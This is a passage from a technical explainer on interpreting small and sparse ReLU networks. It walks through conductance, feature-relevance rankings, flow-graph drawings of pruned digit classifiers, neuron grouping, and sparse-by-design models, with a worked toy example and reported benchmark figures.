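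The procedure can also explain why the network did *not* predict some other class. If that class can't win in the current region, the procedure searches for an on/off pattern in which it can, switching as few neurons as possible. For A, switching on h1 is enough, so the explanation is that 2x1 doesn't exceed x2. This condition separates the two regions, but meeting it need not change the prediction. For example, raising x1 to 0.6 switches on h1, but A only reaches 0.4 while B stays at 3.

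Woods and colleagues conclude that an explanation's readability depends mainly on the sparsity of the network and the number of input features. Each neuron can add an inequality, which can involve every feature but involves only a few if the weights are sparse. An explanation can instead list the corners of the region these inequalities describe. This list doesn't get longer simply because the network has more neurons, but even a plain box in 20 dimensions has more than a million corners. Woods and colleagues reasoned from the form of the explanations, without experiments or user tests, and say that real users still need to assess the explanations.

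Measurements in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) support the part about neurons. Its method also produces sets of inequalities that guarantee a class. The method starts from a proof that a given input can't belong to any other class and extracts conditions sufficient for that proof. At its middle setting, the explanations averaged 51 inequalities for a network with 50 hidden neurons and 2 classes, about 46 for one with 40 neurons and 7 classes, and 209 for a digit classifier with 200 neurons and 10 classes. These averages are almost exactly one inequality per hidden neuron plus one per competing class.

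Removing redundant conditions can often shorten the explanations, but it takes more time. On the smallest problem, with another setting, an exhaustive search for redundant conditions reduced the average from 51 conditions to about 4, but took 17 seconds per input instead of 0.04. For the digit classifier, the same setting reached the two-hour limit even with a lighter search.

The argument about sparse weights is convincing for the first layer. In the toy network, no condition involves more than two features, but the effect weakens with depth. If a second-layer neuron takes input from ten neurons, and each of those takes input from ten pixels, its condition can involve 100 pixels even though no neuron has more than ten incoming connections.

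### Conductance

The formula for a single region describes small changes around one input. A different question is how each feature contributed to the difference between this input and some neutral starting point, and through which neurons. *Conductance* answers this by adding up the effects in all the regions along the way. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, define the conductance of neuron y for feature i as

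Cond(i, y) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) × (∂y/∂x_i) dα

F is the class score, x is the input and x′ is the baseline, such as an all-black image. The integral runs along the straight line from x′ to x, with both gradients taken at x′ + α(x − x′). One gradient measures how the neuron changes with the feature, and the other measures how the class score changes with the neuron. Their product is therefore the part of the feature's effect that passes through that neuron.

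Take the toy input (1, 1, 0.5, 0), a baseline of all zeros, and class B. Moving along the line, h3 is active from the start, while h2 switches on only after a third of the way. This gives:

| Neuron | x1 | x2 | x3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h2 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 |
| h3 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| All neurons | 1 | 1.33 | 0.17 | 2.5 |

The grand total of 2.5 is the difference between B's logit for this input and for the baseline. The bottom row contains the Integrated Gradients of the features, and the last column contains the total conductance of each neuron. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) describes this arrangement in general form. The column for x3 shows that it affects B's logit through two neurons in opposite directions, so its total in the bottom row is small.

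The full table takes a lot of computation for a large network. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) shows that the last column can be computed with less work by integrating over the neuron's own activation, without splitting the result by feature. In the last hidden layer, this total is the outgoing weight times the change in activation from the baseline. This is the contribution score with the baseline's activation in place of the average.

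The credit a feature gets depends heavily on the baseline. If every feature in the baseline is 0.5 instead of zero, x3 gets no credit through any neuron, because it no longer differs from its baseline value. For the same reason, a black baseline gives no credit to black pixels, even though the empty centre of a handwritten zero helps to distinguish it from other digits. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements between attribution methods to choices of this kind. They cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

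Following the whole line does solve one problem with gradients. Dhamdhere and colleagues describe a neuron whose effect on the output levels off at a maximum. Once the output reaches that maximum, the gradient is zero and the neuron appears irrelevant, whereas conductance gives it full credit for the entire rise it caused.

They also compared conductance with ablation on 100 photographs, using a dense image classifier. For the ten filters with the highest conductance in each image, the correlation between conductance and the drop in the class score after removal was 0.79. For plain activations it was 0.07. Activation times gradient had the highest correlation, 0.92, but the test favours this measure because removing filters one at a time is very close to measuring a gradient. On average, removing 3.7 high-conductance filters was enough to change the prediction.

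These tests measure whether a filter matters, but the evidence for what it responds to is weaker. In the image classifier, conductance maps linked one filter to glare and another to red areas, based on a couple of pictures each. Dhamdhere and colleagues did a more careful analysis of a network that rates the sentiment of sentences. They found three filters with high attribution to "not good" in the sentence "this is not good", then searched about 4,000 other sentences for high conductance in the same filters. The matches included negations and weaker qualifications, along with some errors. Filters chosen the same way for "not bad" responded more consistently to negation. The researchers didn't count how often these descriptions held.

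### Which features does the network use at all?

Before working out what each neuron reads, it helps to know which features the network ignores. Chicchi, Buffoni and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Input Feature Relevance via Spectral Neural Networks*, get this information from training itself. They write each weight from feature i to first-layer neuron j as a product:

w_ji = λ_i × ψ_ji

All the weights that leave feature i share the factor λ_i. (The method is called spectral because these factors are eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the layer.) If λ_i is zero, no neuron receives input from the feature, as with x4 in the toy network. Doubling λ_i and halving every ψ_ji would leave the network unchanged, so the method rescales λ_i by the size of the feature's ψ values before ranking the features.

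During training, an L2 penalty pushes λ_i towards zero. Chicchi and colleagues penalise both factors of the product, which probably explains why so many features drop out instead of merely shrinking. Together, the two penalties act more like a single penalty on the overall size of a feature's weights, which can set all of those weights to zero.

They tested the ranking on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. In a network trained to tell fives from nines, the 14 highest-ranked pixels, 1.8% of the total, gave about 90% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. These pixels are in the upper right of the image, where a nine has a closed loop and a five has a gap. With all ten digits, accuracy also rose as they added pixels in order of rank.

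The ranking depends on the length of training and the strength of the penalty. With fewer passes through the data and a weaker penalty, the relevant pixels were spread over almost the whole image. In a second application, a network estimated the metal content of stars from their light and reached its lowest error with about 30 wavelengths, 0.7% of the input. Several of the strongest were at absorption lines that astronomers already use for this purpose. However, a network trained for less time used many more wavelengths and had essentially the same test error, so the short list of features is only one of the solutions the network could have learned.

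The ranking is also for the whole network, so it narrows down which features a neuron could respond to, but the neuron's own role still has to be determined from its weights. For example, Chicchi and colleagues built a dataset with pairs of features that were equal in one class and often had opposite signs in the other, so that neither feature was informative by itself. The method correctly gave both features in a pair the same high score, but the scores don't show that the features matter only together. A ReLU network could compare two such features, a and b, with the neurons ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a), both supporting the second class. The path sums from a and b to that class would then be zero, but the incoming weights of either neuron would show the comparison.

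### Named features and correlated features

A single pixel means little, so people recognise the role of a neuron with pixel inputs by seeing many of its weights together as a shape. Features in tabular data don't form a shape, but each one already has a meaning, so a short bar chart can fully describe a neuron's inputs.

*Titanic Basic Interpret*, a tutorial for the attribution library Captum, uses a small dense network with 12 neurons in its first layer to predict which Titanic passengers survived. The network is about 82% accurate on test data. Averaged over the test passengers, the conductance of neuron 0 is −0.128 for age and no more than 0.02 in size for any other feature. Neuron 10 has −0.210 for being male and −0.116 for travelling third class, with smaller values for the rest. These values show, with no picture to interpret, that neuron 0 lowers the predicted chance of survival mainly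 because of age, and neuron 10 mainly because of sex and class.

The split of credit between the "male" and "female" columns is less certain than it looks, because exactly one of them is 1 for every passenger. Adding the same amount to a neuron's weights for both columns and subtracting it from the bias leaves the neuron's activation unchanged for every real passenger. It changes the conductance, though, because the baseline is a passenger of age zero who is neither male nor female and has no ticket class. Such a change could even move all of the credit for sex into the "female" column. The data determine only the difference between the two weights, so the defensible input role is "distinguishes men from women".

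Looser correlations cause a similar problem. Suppose that in the toy network's data x4 always equals x1. Then x4 predicts the activation of h3 exactly as well as x1 does, although h3 has no connection to x4. Whether x4 gets any credit depends on what it means for a feature to be absent. Sarpong and Commey distinguish two common definitions:

- Replace the absent features with reference values and leave the others as they are. x4 then gets no credit, because changing it does nothing.
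- Average the prediction over the inputs that share the known values. x4 then gets credit, because knowing it reveals x1.

The two definitions agree only when the features are independent. The first definition is the natural choice for a neuron's input role, because that role is a claim about what the network computes. Its drawback is that it tests the network on feature combinations that never occur in the data, where training has not constrained the output.

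Sparsity can make correlated features more misleading. If two features are nearly duplicates, a sparse network may keep the connections from one and drop those from the other, and a second training run may do the opposite. A drawing can correctly show that a neuron takes input from cholesterol and not from a closely related blood value, but this doesn't mean cholesterol is the better predictor, let alone the cause.

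Labbaf and colleagues object that analysing single neurons misses how neurons depend on one another, and that the relationships between features are what matter. Their explanations for a network that predicts heart attack risk from 13 medical measurements include a joint condition on age and cholesterol, which separate limits on each couldn't express. The objection is fair for anything several neurons compute together, but a single first-layer neuron can also express a relationship between features. For example, h3 is active exactly when x1 is greater than x3, and a bar chart of its two weights is enough to show this.

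## How is a sparse network drawn, and what can be read from the drawing?

The usual drawing of a network has a circle for each neuron and a line for each nonzero weight. A flow graph is more detailed, with a separate vertex for every operation, so a patient person could follow it by hand from the input to the logits. For h1 = ReLU(2x1 − x2) in the toy network, the usual drawing has three circles and two lines, while the flow graph has six vertices (two inputs, two multiplications, a sum and a ReLU) and five edges.

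Böhm and colleagues drew pruned networks this way in *Sparsity and interpretability?* (2020), which consists mostly of interactive pictures. They wanted to know whether sparser models are easier to interpret. There is no agreed measure of interpretability, so they relied on their own judgement of the drawings.

### A complete drawing of a digit classifier

The main network Böhm and colleagues studied classifies MNIST digits. It has 784 input pixels, two hidden layers of 32 ReLU neurons, ten outputs and 26,432 weights. They used the lottery-ticket procedure to prune it to 539 weights, about 2% of the original number. Accuracy fell from above 95% to 90.5%, so the error rate roughly doubled.

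Even so, the pruned network's flow graph had 963 vertices and 1,173 edges, and they found it too dense to give any insight into how the network behaves.

Their flow graphs can also label an operation with the range of values it could produce, calculated forward from the inputs. In the toy network, where every feature is between 0 and 1, the total 2x1 − x2 must be between −1 and 2, so h1 is between 0 and 2. These ranges include every possible value but can be too wide, because the calculation treats each operation's inputs as independent. For B = 2h2 + h3, the maximums of 1.5 for h2 and 1 for h3 give an upper limit of 4. But h2 reaches 1.5 only when x3 is 1, and h3 is then zero. The true maximum of B is 3. We can therefore use a range to prove that a neuron never activates, but not that it ever reaches the top of its range.

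### Making the drawing readable

Most of the clutter came from the lines between the pixels and the first hidden layer. Böhm and colleagues replaced these lines with one weight image per first-layer neuron, in which green pixels mark positive weights, red negative weights and grey zero weights. Each image represents up to 784 multiplications and their sum. Some images had recognisable shapes, while others looked like randomly scattered pixels.

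They also drew a separate graph for each output class, containing only the operations that lead to it. This makes each graph smaller but hides which neurons several classes share. In the toy network, h3 would appear in the graphs for A and B, but neither graph would show that its main effect is to work against C. The graph for C would be a single number, 0.5.

Other drawings showed the network processing one image at a time. The thickness of each line showed the size of the number passing along it, and the colour showed its sign, with grey for exactly zero. Next to each weight image, a second picture showed the weights multiplied pixel by pixel with the input, so the reader could see which parts of the digit the neuron responded to. For the toy input (1, 0, 0, 1), such a drawing would have a thick green line from h1 towards A, a thinner one from h3, and a grey one from h2.

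The part of the graph after the first layer was still hard to follow. Pruning the first layer had done little to simplify the drawing, because a weight image takes up the same space even if most of its pixels are grey. Böhm and colleagues therefore left that layer unpruned and pruned the other two much more heavily. The new network was more accurate (93.5%), and the graph for each output fitted into one clear diagram.

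This second network kept about 95% of the original weights. The first layer accounts for 25,088 of the original 26,432, or 94.9%, so very few of the 1,344 weights in the later layers can have remained. The network as a whole is hardly sparse, yet it is the easier of the two to read. The number of nonzero weights is a poor measure of readability because a weight inside a picture counts the same as one that needs its own line.

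In the second network, Böhm and colleagues found it much clearer what happened to each first-layer neuron's activation after that layer, but less clear from the pictures what the neuron detected.

One reader of the study objected that anyone who wants a readable classifier should train a decision tree, which sorts inputs through a series of simple questions. The reader saw the network as mostly an elaborate way of turning an image into a short list of numbers. This fairly describes the second version, whose dense first layer turns 784 pixels into 32 activations before the readable part begins. A tree could classify those activations instead, and it might do just as well. But training a tree doesn't explain an existing network, and a tree can't easily add up many small pieces of evidence the way a logit does. For people who find trees too restrictive, the same reader suggested deciding in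 advance which operations count as interpretable and training a structure made only of those.

### Reading the digit classifier

The simplest result is that in the second network, the logit for the digit 2 is the same for every image. Rohin Shah gives its value as −2.39 in a commentary in the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI alignment research. This is presumably the output's bias, since the study pruned only weights. The network predicts 2 exactly when the other nine logits are all below −2.39, whether or not the image looks like a 2. As with class C in the toy network, the prediction is explained by the graphs of the other nine digits, not by the digit's own graph.

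A digit classifier can work with a constant logit for 2 because only the differences between logits matter. Subtracting the logit for 2 from all ten logits of any digit classifier would preserve those differences and make the logit for 2 always zero. Ten classes therefore need only nine varying scores, and a network trained to be sparse can use fewer weights by keeping the tenth constant. Another training run might well produce a constant logit for a different digit, or for none.

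The graph for a single image of a 1 shows that the score for 0 was low largely because of one neuron that responds to pixels in the middle of the image, where a 0 is empty. The graph for an image of a 6 shows that some of the neurons that support 0 were active, but the response to the central pixels outweighed them.

Another reader noticed that the network identifies most digits by ruling the others out. In one of the drawings, this reader counted two first-layer neurons that work as "not-a-0" detectors, which respond to pixels in the centre, near the corners or at the extreme edges. The reader also counted two that are roughly "not-a-9" detectors, though they affect 0 and 4 too, and three "not-a-4" detectors.

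A "not-a-4" detector is different from a "4" detector with its sign reversed. If s measures how much an image differs from a 4, a neuron ReLU(s) with a negative weight to class 4 can lower that class's logit but never raise it. The neuron has the same effect on all images without forbidden pixels, however good or bad a 4 they contain. A neuron ReLU(−s) with a positive weight raises the logit for good 4s and has no effect on it for bad ones. In a network that relies on the first kind of neuron, a class can win by default, much as the digit 2 does.

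Both detectors for "not a 1" respond strongly to the bottom end of a 7, near the edge of the image. This is puzzling because a 1 also has a bottom end. The reader's explanation is that MNIST centres each digit on its centre of mass, which moves a 7 down because it is top-heavy, so its bottom end reaches further from the middle than that of a 1.

A rough calculation supports this. A 1 made of a vertical stroke 20 pixels high has its centre of mass halfway up, so it extends 10 pixels above and below the centre of the image. Adding a horizontal bar of 10 pixels at the top makes a crude 7. The centre of mass moves up to about 7 pixels from the top, so the digit extends about 7 pixels above the centre of the image and 13 below it. Ink more than 10 pixels below the centre is then good evidence against a 1.

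The same calculation would also explain why the network seems to require the top few rows to be blank for a 7, which surprised Shah. A centred 7 doesn't reach as high as most digits. The reader similarly argued that the tail of a 2 extends right into an area that a 3 rarely occupies, because most of a 3's ink is on its right side and centring shifts the digit left.

If this is correct, the network can classify digits mostly by how far the ink extends in each direction, without distinguishing straight lines from curves or detecting how strokes join. A direct test would be to centre the digits by their outer edges instead and retrain the network, because the reader expects the retrained network to need a very different strategy. The study does not include this experiment.

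### What follows from the drawing and what the reader adds

Shah liked the method because it shows exactly what the network does instead of "rationalizing" an explanation. This is true of the arithmetic, except that the printed numbers are rounded to two decimals. The interpretations above go beyond the arithmetic, some more than others.

It is certain that the logit for 2 is constant for every possible image, and that ink at a given pixel raises or lowers a particular neuron's weighted sum. The explanation of why a particular 1 was not classified as a 0 is also exact, but only for that image. Böhm and colleagues showed six test images per network and didn't count how often the same neuron keeps other 1s from being classified as 0s. The name "not-a-4 detector" is a person's summary of a picture, and it could fail on images nobody looked at. The centring argument is about why training produced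 these weights, which a drawing of the finished network can't show.

The study's other example is CartPole, a standard exercise in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on top. Böhm and colleagues trained a network for this task and pruned it after it reached the maximum score. In the drawing of the pruned network, no line leads from the cart's velocity to the output, and the pruned controller still got the maximum score.

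Cart velocity therefore has no effect on this controller's decisions, which is a stronger result than any number of test runs could give. This also shows that a controller can succeed without using the velocity input. Velocity may still be relevant to the task, since the remaining inputs may carry some of the same information.

A missing line supports this kind of conclusion only if the drawing is complete. Gao and colleagues draw circuits from language models, which have far too many parts to show in full. Their diagrams grey out inactive parts of the circuit, leave out irrelevant layers, and show only the relevant route through attention, the mechanism that passes information between positions in a text. A connection missing from such a diagram may still have a nonzero weight that doesn't matter for the chosen task.

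Readers also need to check what the colours mean. Gao and colleagues draw positive weights in red and negative ones in blue, but Böhm and colleagues use red for negative weights.

### Where the complete drawing fails

Shah expected the method not to scale to larger models, because it leaves nothing out and so quickly becomes complicated. Böhm and colleagues had this problem with a small convolutional network for the same digits. It had three convolutional layers with six channels each, followed by a dense layer, and they pruned these four layers to 6, 23, 23 and 135 weights. The total of 187 weights was about a third of the number in the first pruned network. Accuracy was only 80%, and the graph for a single output, the digit 7, still had 1,659 vertices.

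A convolutional network applies the same filter all over the image. A 3 × 3 filter fits into a 28 × 28 image at 26 × 26 = 676 positions, so one surviving weight in the first layer can be used in 676 multiplications. The flow graph shows each required multiplication separately. Pruning removes weights, but the remaining ones are still reused across the image.

Here the weight count is misleading in the opposite direction, since the network with the fewest weights has the least readable graph. A more compact drawing could show each filter once, with a note that it applies at every position, but it would no longer show which positions matter for the 7.

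### Drawing groups instead of neurons

Merging neurons that have similar connections also shrinks a drawing. Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017), in *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks*, trained small networks with an L1 penalty, ignored all weights below a threshold, and sorted the neurons of each layer into groups they called communities.

Watanabe and colleagues put two neurons in the same layer into one group if they tend to connect to the same neurons in the layers before and after. Their procedure alternates between estimating each group's typical connections and reassigning neurons to the groups that fit them best. Standard methods for finding communities can't work here because they look for members that are closely connected to one another, and neurons in the same layer don't connect to each other.

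The drawing then has one line, a "bundled connection", for all the weights between two groups. In one version of the method, the line appears if the share of possible connections that exist is large enough:

connections between groups a and b / (neurons in a × neurons in b) ≥ threshold

If a group of 4 neurons and a group of 5 have 6 of the 20 possible connections between them, the share is 6/20 = 0.3, so the drawing shows a line between the groups at a threshold of 0.25 but not at 0.35.

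To test the grouping, they generated data from three separate networks and trained one larger network on the merged data. The method recovered the three separate parts. When they added bundles of connections between randomly chosen groups in the original networks, the method still sorted the neurons almost correctly with up to seven bundles, but failed with eight or more.

Watanabe and colleagues also tried their method on real data about 1,905 Japanese municipalities. One chain of groups led from the working-age population and the numbers of households and executives to the numbers of single, elderly and nuclear-family households. This is plausible, but there was no known structure to compare it with. They acknowledge that what someone learns from such a drawing depends partly on the analyst, and that they had no statistical test for it.

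A year later they also acknowledged that the picture changes greatly with the threshold for bundled connections. Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2018), in *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks*, therefore replaced the lines with measured effects. These amount to ablation by the average, applied to input features and to whole groups:

- effect of feature i on group c = the square root of the average, over all training inputs, of the summed squared changes in the group's activations when feature i takes its average value
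- effect of group c on output j = the square root of the average squared change in output j when every neuron in the group takes its average activation

The neuron h1 can be treated as a group of one. For the three toy inputs (1, 0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 1), its activations are 2, 0 and 0, which average 2/3. Replacing each activation with this average changes A's logit by 2.67 for the first input and by 1.33 for each of the other two, so the effect of h1 on A is about 1.9. The effect would be the same if h1's weight to A were −2 instead of 2. Squaring removes the sign, so these measures show which classes a group affects but not whether it supports or opposes them.

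In one experiment, a network predicted next month's consumer prices for taro, radish and carrot from the previous 36 months. Each prediction depended mainly on the same vegetable's price one month earlier, and the taro prediction also used the price a year earlier. One group in the first hidden layer collected last month's prices for all three vegetables, while another also used prices from one and two years before. Using prices from earlier years makes sense for seasonal crops. The missing signs matter little here because one can guess that a high price last month raises the forecast.

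The signs matter more with images. A second network sorted 20 × 20 pixel drawings into ten shapes, and one group of central pixels had a strong effect on "cross", "ribbon" and "face". A cross and a ribbon have an X in the centre, whereas a face is blank there. Watanabe and colleagues note that their method shows which pixels the network uses together but not how it uses them. They could guess that ink in the centre favours a cross and a blank centre favours a face, but only because they had designed the shapes. Several groups in the same layer also had similar effects, so it was hard to give each a distinct role.

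They describe the results as independent of any threshold. This is true of the two formulas, but the grouping depends on a cut-off for small weights and on the number of groups, which was chosen beforehand (three for the vegetables and ten for the shapes).

Watanabe (2018), in *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation*, addresses the missing signs and the fixed number of groups. The method describes each hidden neuron by its positive or negative correlation with every input feature and every output, then merges similar neurons step by step into a tree. A reader can cut the tree into a few large groups or many small ones.

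Correlation is a weaker basis than ablation, however, because a neuron can correlate with a feature it has no connection to, as h3 does with x4 when x4 duplicates x1. The tree shows the direction of each relationship but not whether the network uses it, which a plain drawing of the nonzero weights does show.

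## Can a small network be built so that its neurons are readable?

Pruning usually starts from a network trained for accuracy, so whether the remaining neurons are readable is partly luck. Researchers have also tried to design networks to be readable. Some make the whole network sparse, from the input features to the output classes. Others keep a dense network and make only its last layer sparse, so people can see which few neurons decide each class. The first approach lets people trace a prediction back to the input features, but it has worked mainly on tables of data and simple images. The second works on much larger networks, but it doesn't explain how the neurons get their activations.

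### A probability for every connection

*Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning through Input-skip Latent Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (Høyheim, Skaaret-Lund and colleagues, 2026) makes the whole network sparse. Its networks are Bayesian, so training produces a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single number. Each weight also has a switch. The weight is exactly zero when the switch is off and follows a bell curve when it is on. Training learns the mean and spread of each weight's bell curve and the probability that its switch is on.

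In an ordinary network, a feature has to pass through every hidden layer, even if its effect on the output is linear. Høyheim and colleagues also connect every feature directly to every later layer, including the output. In the toy network, this would add 12 possible weights, from the four features to the three classes. The extra connections make the network larger before training but can make it much smaller afterwards, because a single direct weight can replace a chain through several neurons.

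After training, the method keeps the connections whose switch is more likely to be on than off. It then deletes every weight that is not on a complete path from a feature to an output. For example, if the toy network lost the weight from h2 to B, the weights from x2 and x3 into h2 would have no effect, so this step would remove them. The step also removes the outgoing weights of a neuron that has no incoming weights, because such a neuron only passes on a constant, which a bias can do instead.

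This last step greatly affects the published numbers. An earlier version of the method kept about 10% of the weights on MNIST, while this one keeps about 0.09%. Høyheim and colleagues caution that the gap doesn't necessarily reflect a notable difference between the methods, because the new count leaves out weights on incomplete paths.

They tested two versions of the method on five real datasets. The table shows medians over ten runs for the version that lets the weights within a layer depend on each other. The last column gives results for a linear model with the same kind of switches and no hidden neurons.

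| Data | Possible weights | Weights left | Result | Longest path | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours, 2 classes | 5,580 | 4.5 | 96.5% | 1 | 98.2% |
| Abalone, number of shell rings | 43,809 | 11 | correlation 0.78 | 2 | correlation 0.76 |
| Mouse proteins, 8 classes | 62,216 | 98.5 | 97.2% | 1 | 96.3% |
| Faces, 3 expressions | 969,112 | 24 | 58.3% | 1 | 60.9% |
| MNIST digits, 10 classes | 1,314,640 | 886.5 | 96.7% | 3 | 91.9% |

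(The abstract gives 97% accuracy with 935 weights for MNIST. These are the highest accuracy and the largest weight count over the ten runs.)

A longest path of 1 means that every remaining feature connects directly to an output, so on three of the five datasets the network is readable because it has no hidden neurons left. This is reasonable for the breast tumours, where the linear model does about as well, with a difference of one tumour in a test set of 57. On the faces, though, it loses accuracy. A Bayesian network with a different sparsity method classified 68.4% of them correctly, using about 3,400 weights.

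Hidden neurons matter most for the digits, where the network beats the linear model by almost five percentage points. But Høyheim and colleagues interpret the digit network by class rather than by neuron. Their map for the digit 6 shows that the network uses pixels in the lower left, where a 6 has ink, and in the upper right, where a 6 usually has none. The map combines all the paths to that class, so it doesn't show what any single neuron does. Higher accuracy also required more weights, since a network with a mild L1 penalty reached 98.4% but kept about 12,300 of them.

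### Contributions with error bars

To explain a single prediction, Høyheim and colleagues use the exact linear formula for the input's region. Each feature's slope in that formula is its contribution per unit. Because the weights have distributions, they can draw many sets of weights, compute the slopes for each set, and report the range that contains 95% of them. Suppose the toy network's weight from h2 to B had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, with everything else fixed. For the input (0, 1, 1, 0), the slope of B for x2 would then be 2, with a range of about 1.8 to 2.2.

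These ranges leave out uncertainty about which connections exist. The sampling changes the sizes of the weights but not the set of connections, so it treats a connection with a 51% probability of existing as certain and one with a 49% probability as absent.

The networks in the table use an S-shaped function instead of ReLU, so the exact explanations don't apply to them. Høyheim and colleagues trained separate ReLU networks for the explanations, including a digit classifier with 1,115 weights and 95.47% accuracy. For an image of a 7, this classifier counts the ink at the top as evidence for a 7 and against a 4. The researchers judged such examples by whether they looked reasonable, which is weak evidence that the explanations help anyone.

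The claim that the method finds the right features has better support. Høyheim and colleagues simulated data with four features, of which only x1 and x2 affected the class. When a linear rule determined the class, the networks started with 1,544 possible weights and ended with exactly two in every run, connecting x1 and x2 directly to the output. When the rule included squares and a product, the networks ended with about 45 or 70 weights, depending on the version, and were 99.8% accurate.

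The researchers then made x3 increasingly correlated with x1. At a correlation of about 0.99, both versions kept x3 in every run for both rules. On the linear rule, one version already did so at about 0.71. A surviving connection therefore doesn't prove that the feature affects the outcome.

### One curve per feature

Ledent and Liu (2025), in *Explainable Neural Networks with Guarantees*, restrict what each part of a network can take as input. Their model, SparXnet, has a fixed number of pathways, K. Each pathway is meant to select one feature and transform it with a function of its own, and the prediction is a weighted sum of the results:

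prediction = β + θ_1 f_1(feature 1) + … + θ_K f_K(feature K)

Here "feature 1" is whichever input the first pathway selects. Because gradient-based training needs gradual changes, each pathway starts with a mixture of all the features. The pathway has a trainable score for each feature. It divides these scores by a number called the temperature, then applies a softmax to get mixing weights that add up to 1. For three features with scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives mixing weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A temperature of 0.1 gives the first feature more than 99.99% of the weight. Training can start with a high temperature, to try out many features, and lower it later.

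Each function f in SparXnet is a dense network, with six layers in one of the experiments, and its neurons are no more readable than usual. The whole pathway still has a readable role, because f is a function of one number and a reader can see what it does by drawing it as a curve.

The drawback is that features can't interact. For example, no sum of one curve for x1 and one for x3 can reproduce the toy neuron h3 = ReLU(x1 − x3). Any such sum has the same total over the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) as over (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the totals for h3 are 0 and 1.

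Ledent and Liu compared SparXnet with other models on six tabular datasets. They measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Dataset | SparXnet | Dense network | Logistic regression | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.899 | 0.887 | 0.854 | 0.924 |
| Breast cancer | 0.989 | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
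| Credit risk | 0.910 | 0.893 | 0.851 | 0.949 |
| Customer churn | 0.832 | 0.754 | 0.837 | 0.838 |
| Heart disease | 0.853 | 0.874 | 0.945 | 0.950 |
| Repeat offending | 0.703 | 0.668 | 0.716 | 0.715 |

Ledent and Liu write that SparXnet is among the top three models on every dataset, but by their own figures it comes fourth on heart disease. More importantly, plain logistic regression does better on four of the six datasets, and it is at least as easy to read. SparXnet has a clear advantage over it only on income and credit risk, where curves seem to fit better than straight lines. (XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, beats SparXnet on all six but is much harder to read.)

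Their example of a readable model is a credit-risk network with six pathways. One curve shows the risk of default rising sharply at interest rates above 20%, and another shows it falling with income, levelling off for middle earners and then falling again. But this network has an AUC of only 0.82, lower than any model in their credit-risk comparison, so the 0.910 in the table doesn't apply to the network whose curves are shown.

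SparXnet selected features well in simulations. With one true feature and two to five irrelevant ones, it chose the true feature in every experiment. With five true features and five irrelevant ones, it usually recovered as many true features as Lasso, a linear method with an L1 penalty, but sometimes slightly fewer, possibly because two pathways can select the same feature. Ledent and Liu acknowledge that the softmax may also give a pathway a mixture of features instead of just one. The "guarantees" in the title are about how many training examples the model needs, and don't cover this problem or whether people understand the curves.

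### Making only the last layer sparse

A list of 20 neurons and their weights might work as an explanation, but a list of 2,048 is too long to explain much. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* takes a trained network, freezes everything before the last layer, and fits a new last layer with a penalty that combines L1 and L2. The L1 part sets weights to zero, and the L2 part makes neurons with similar activations tend to enter the layer together, so the choice between near-duplicates is less arbitrary. The researchers fitted the layer at 100 penalty strengths, then picked the sparsest version whose validation accuracy was within 5% of the best.

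For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, about 20 to 30 neurons per class were enough. The table shows the accuracy of the dense and sparse layers with all their neurons and with only the highest-weighted ones (ten for images, five for text).

| Task | Dense, all | Dense, top only | Sparse, all | Sparse, top only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 74.0% | 58.5% | 72.2% | 69.8% |
| Places, 10 classes | 83.3% | 83.6% | 77.4% | 77.4% |
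| Sentiment, 2 classes | 91.5% | 53.1% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Toxic comments, 2 classes | 83.3% | 55.4% | 82.5% | 82.3% |

The text results show that a dense layer's largest weights can be a poor guide to how it makes predictions. Used alone, the neurons with the five largest weights in the dense sentiment layer do little better than guessing, while the top five in the sparse layer perform as well as the whole layer. The ten-class Places network is an exception, since its dense layer works as well with only the top neurons as with all of them. Sparsity also reduces accuracy the most in this network.

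Unlike the two whole-network designs, this one had a substantial test with people. The researchers showed online workers five neurons that a layer used for an ImageNet class, along with the neurons' weights. Each neuron was represented by a synthetic image that strongly activates it. The workers, who did not know the class, chose which of three photographs the network would score highest for it. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The workers were right in 63.0% of the tasks for the sparse layer and 35.6% for the dense one. The advantage remained when the correct photograph showed an object from another class (57.3% against 30.6%), so the workers were predicting the network's behaviour and not just recognizing the object.

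Both layers use the same neurons and differ only in their weights. In this experiment, sparsity selected neurons that together gave people a better idea of what the network would do, but it didn't make any individual neuron easier to read.

The result may not carry over to ordinary networks. The study used a network trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input images, because synthetic images for such networks are easier to interpret. With the sparse layer, that network was only 57.65% accurate and used about 39 neurons per class.

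Interventions also support the method. In over 30% of the sparse ImageNet classifier's errors, setting a single neuron to zero corrected the prediction. People who looked at the misclassified images without knowing either class said they saw the pattern for the wrongly predicted class in about 71% of them, compared with 17% for a randomly chosen neuron's pattern.

The most useful example concerns a language model that an earlier project had trained to stop treating the names of religions and other groups as signs of a toxic comment. In the sparse layer, these words were strong evidence *against* toxicity. When the researchers added "christianity" to comments that the model had correctly labelled toxic, the label changed to non-toxic 74.4% of the time with the sparse layer and 62.2% of the time with the original dense layer. Examining the sparse layer had therefore helped the researchers find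 a fault in the original model.

### Replacing the last layers with a tree

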